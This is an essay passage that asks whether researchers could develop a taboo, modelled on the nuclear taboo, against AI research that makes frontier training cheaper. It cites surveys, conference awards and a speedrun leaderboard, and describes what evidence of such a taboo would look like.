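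Some researchers refuse to work on making AI more capable, and a few, such as Jacob Coxon, have left frontier companies with public warnings. But refusal isn't the norm even among people who worry about AI. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa complains of constantly meeting capabilities researchers in effective altruism, a movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. "I thought that we agreed capabilities research was really bad," Agrippa writes. One complaint is little evidence of how common such researchers are, but many people who fear superintelligence work at Anthropic and its competitors. They often argue that careful people should be at the frontier, so they see the job as a duty.

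Public objections mostly concern the goal of the research. Scher and colleagues point to a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people, including researchers, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that focusing on an idea as contested as AGI makes the field worse at choosing goals. A researcher could agree with both and still work on making training cheaper.

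In the 2023 survey of people who publish at top AI conferences, about 35% wanted AI to progress more slowly over the next five years than it was at the time, 27% wanted the same speed, and 38% wanted it to go faster. Researchers this divided didn't treat progress as taboo, though opinion may have shifted since.

Researchers who make AI cheaper still publish openly and win prizes. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave a best-paper award to a team from DeepSeek and several universities for a method that reduces the computation needed to train and run models on long texts. Later that year NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, honored a team led by Alibaba researchers for a small change to the transformer that makes training more stable. Other people do this work for fun, competing on a public leaderboard to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 on eight H100s as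 fast as possible. Between mid-2024 and late 2025 they cut the record from 45 minutes to under three.

The taboo would have to take hold in China as well as the United States, because Chinese companies still publish methods that make frontier AI cheaper to train. If only American researchers became ashamed of this work, they would give up some of their own discoveries but could still read about everyone else's.

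### What a taboo would look like

Tannenwald looks for evidence of the nuclear taboo in how people talk, in institutions and in behavior. The same kinds of evidence would show a taboo on research that makes training cheaper. Authors who now boast about how much compute their method saves would instead explain why it was safe to publish. Job candidates would leave such work off their résumés. Surveys could track the taboo by asking researchers whether they would be embarrassed to tell a colleague they had halved the cost of training a frontier model.

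If this research were taboo, conferences would reject papers that made general-purpose training cheaper, and universities would refuse grants for such work. A rule at one conference would have little effect if authors sent their papers to another, so the rule would have to spread to the major conferences in several countries, including China.

The most convincing evidence of a taboo would be people giving something up to observe it. A leading company that keeps a method secret and uses it is protecting an advantage. Commercial interest would be a poor explanation, though, if the company found a method that cut compute tenfold and neither used nor published it, or if a company in DeepSeek's position held back a result that would have made it famous. The clearest sign would be how others reacted if someone published such a method anyway. There would be a taboo if coauthors took their names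 off the paper and nobody would build on it, even where that was legal, but not if other companies tried to hire the author.
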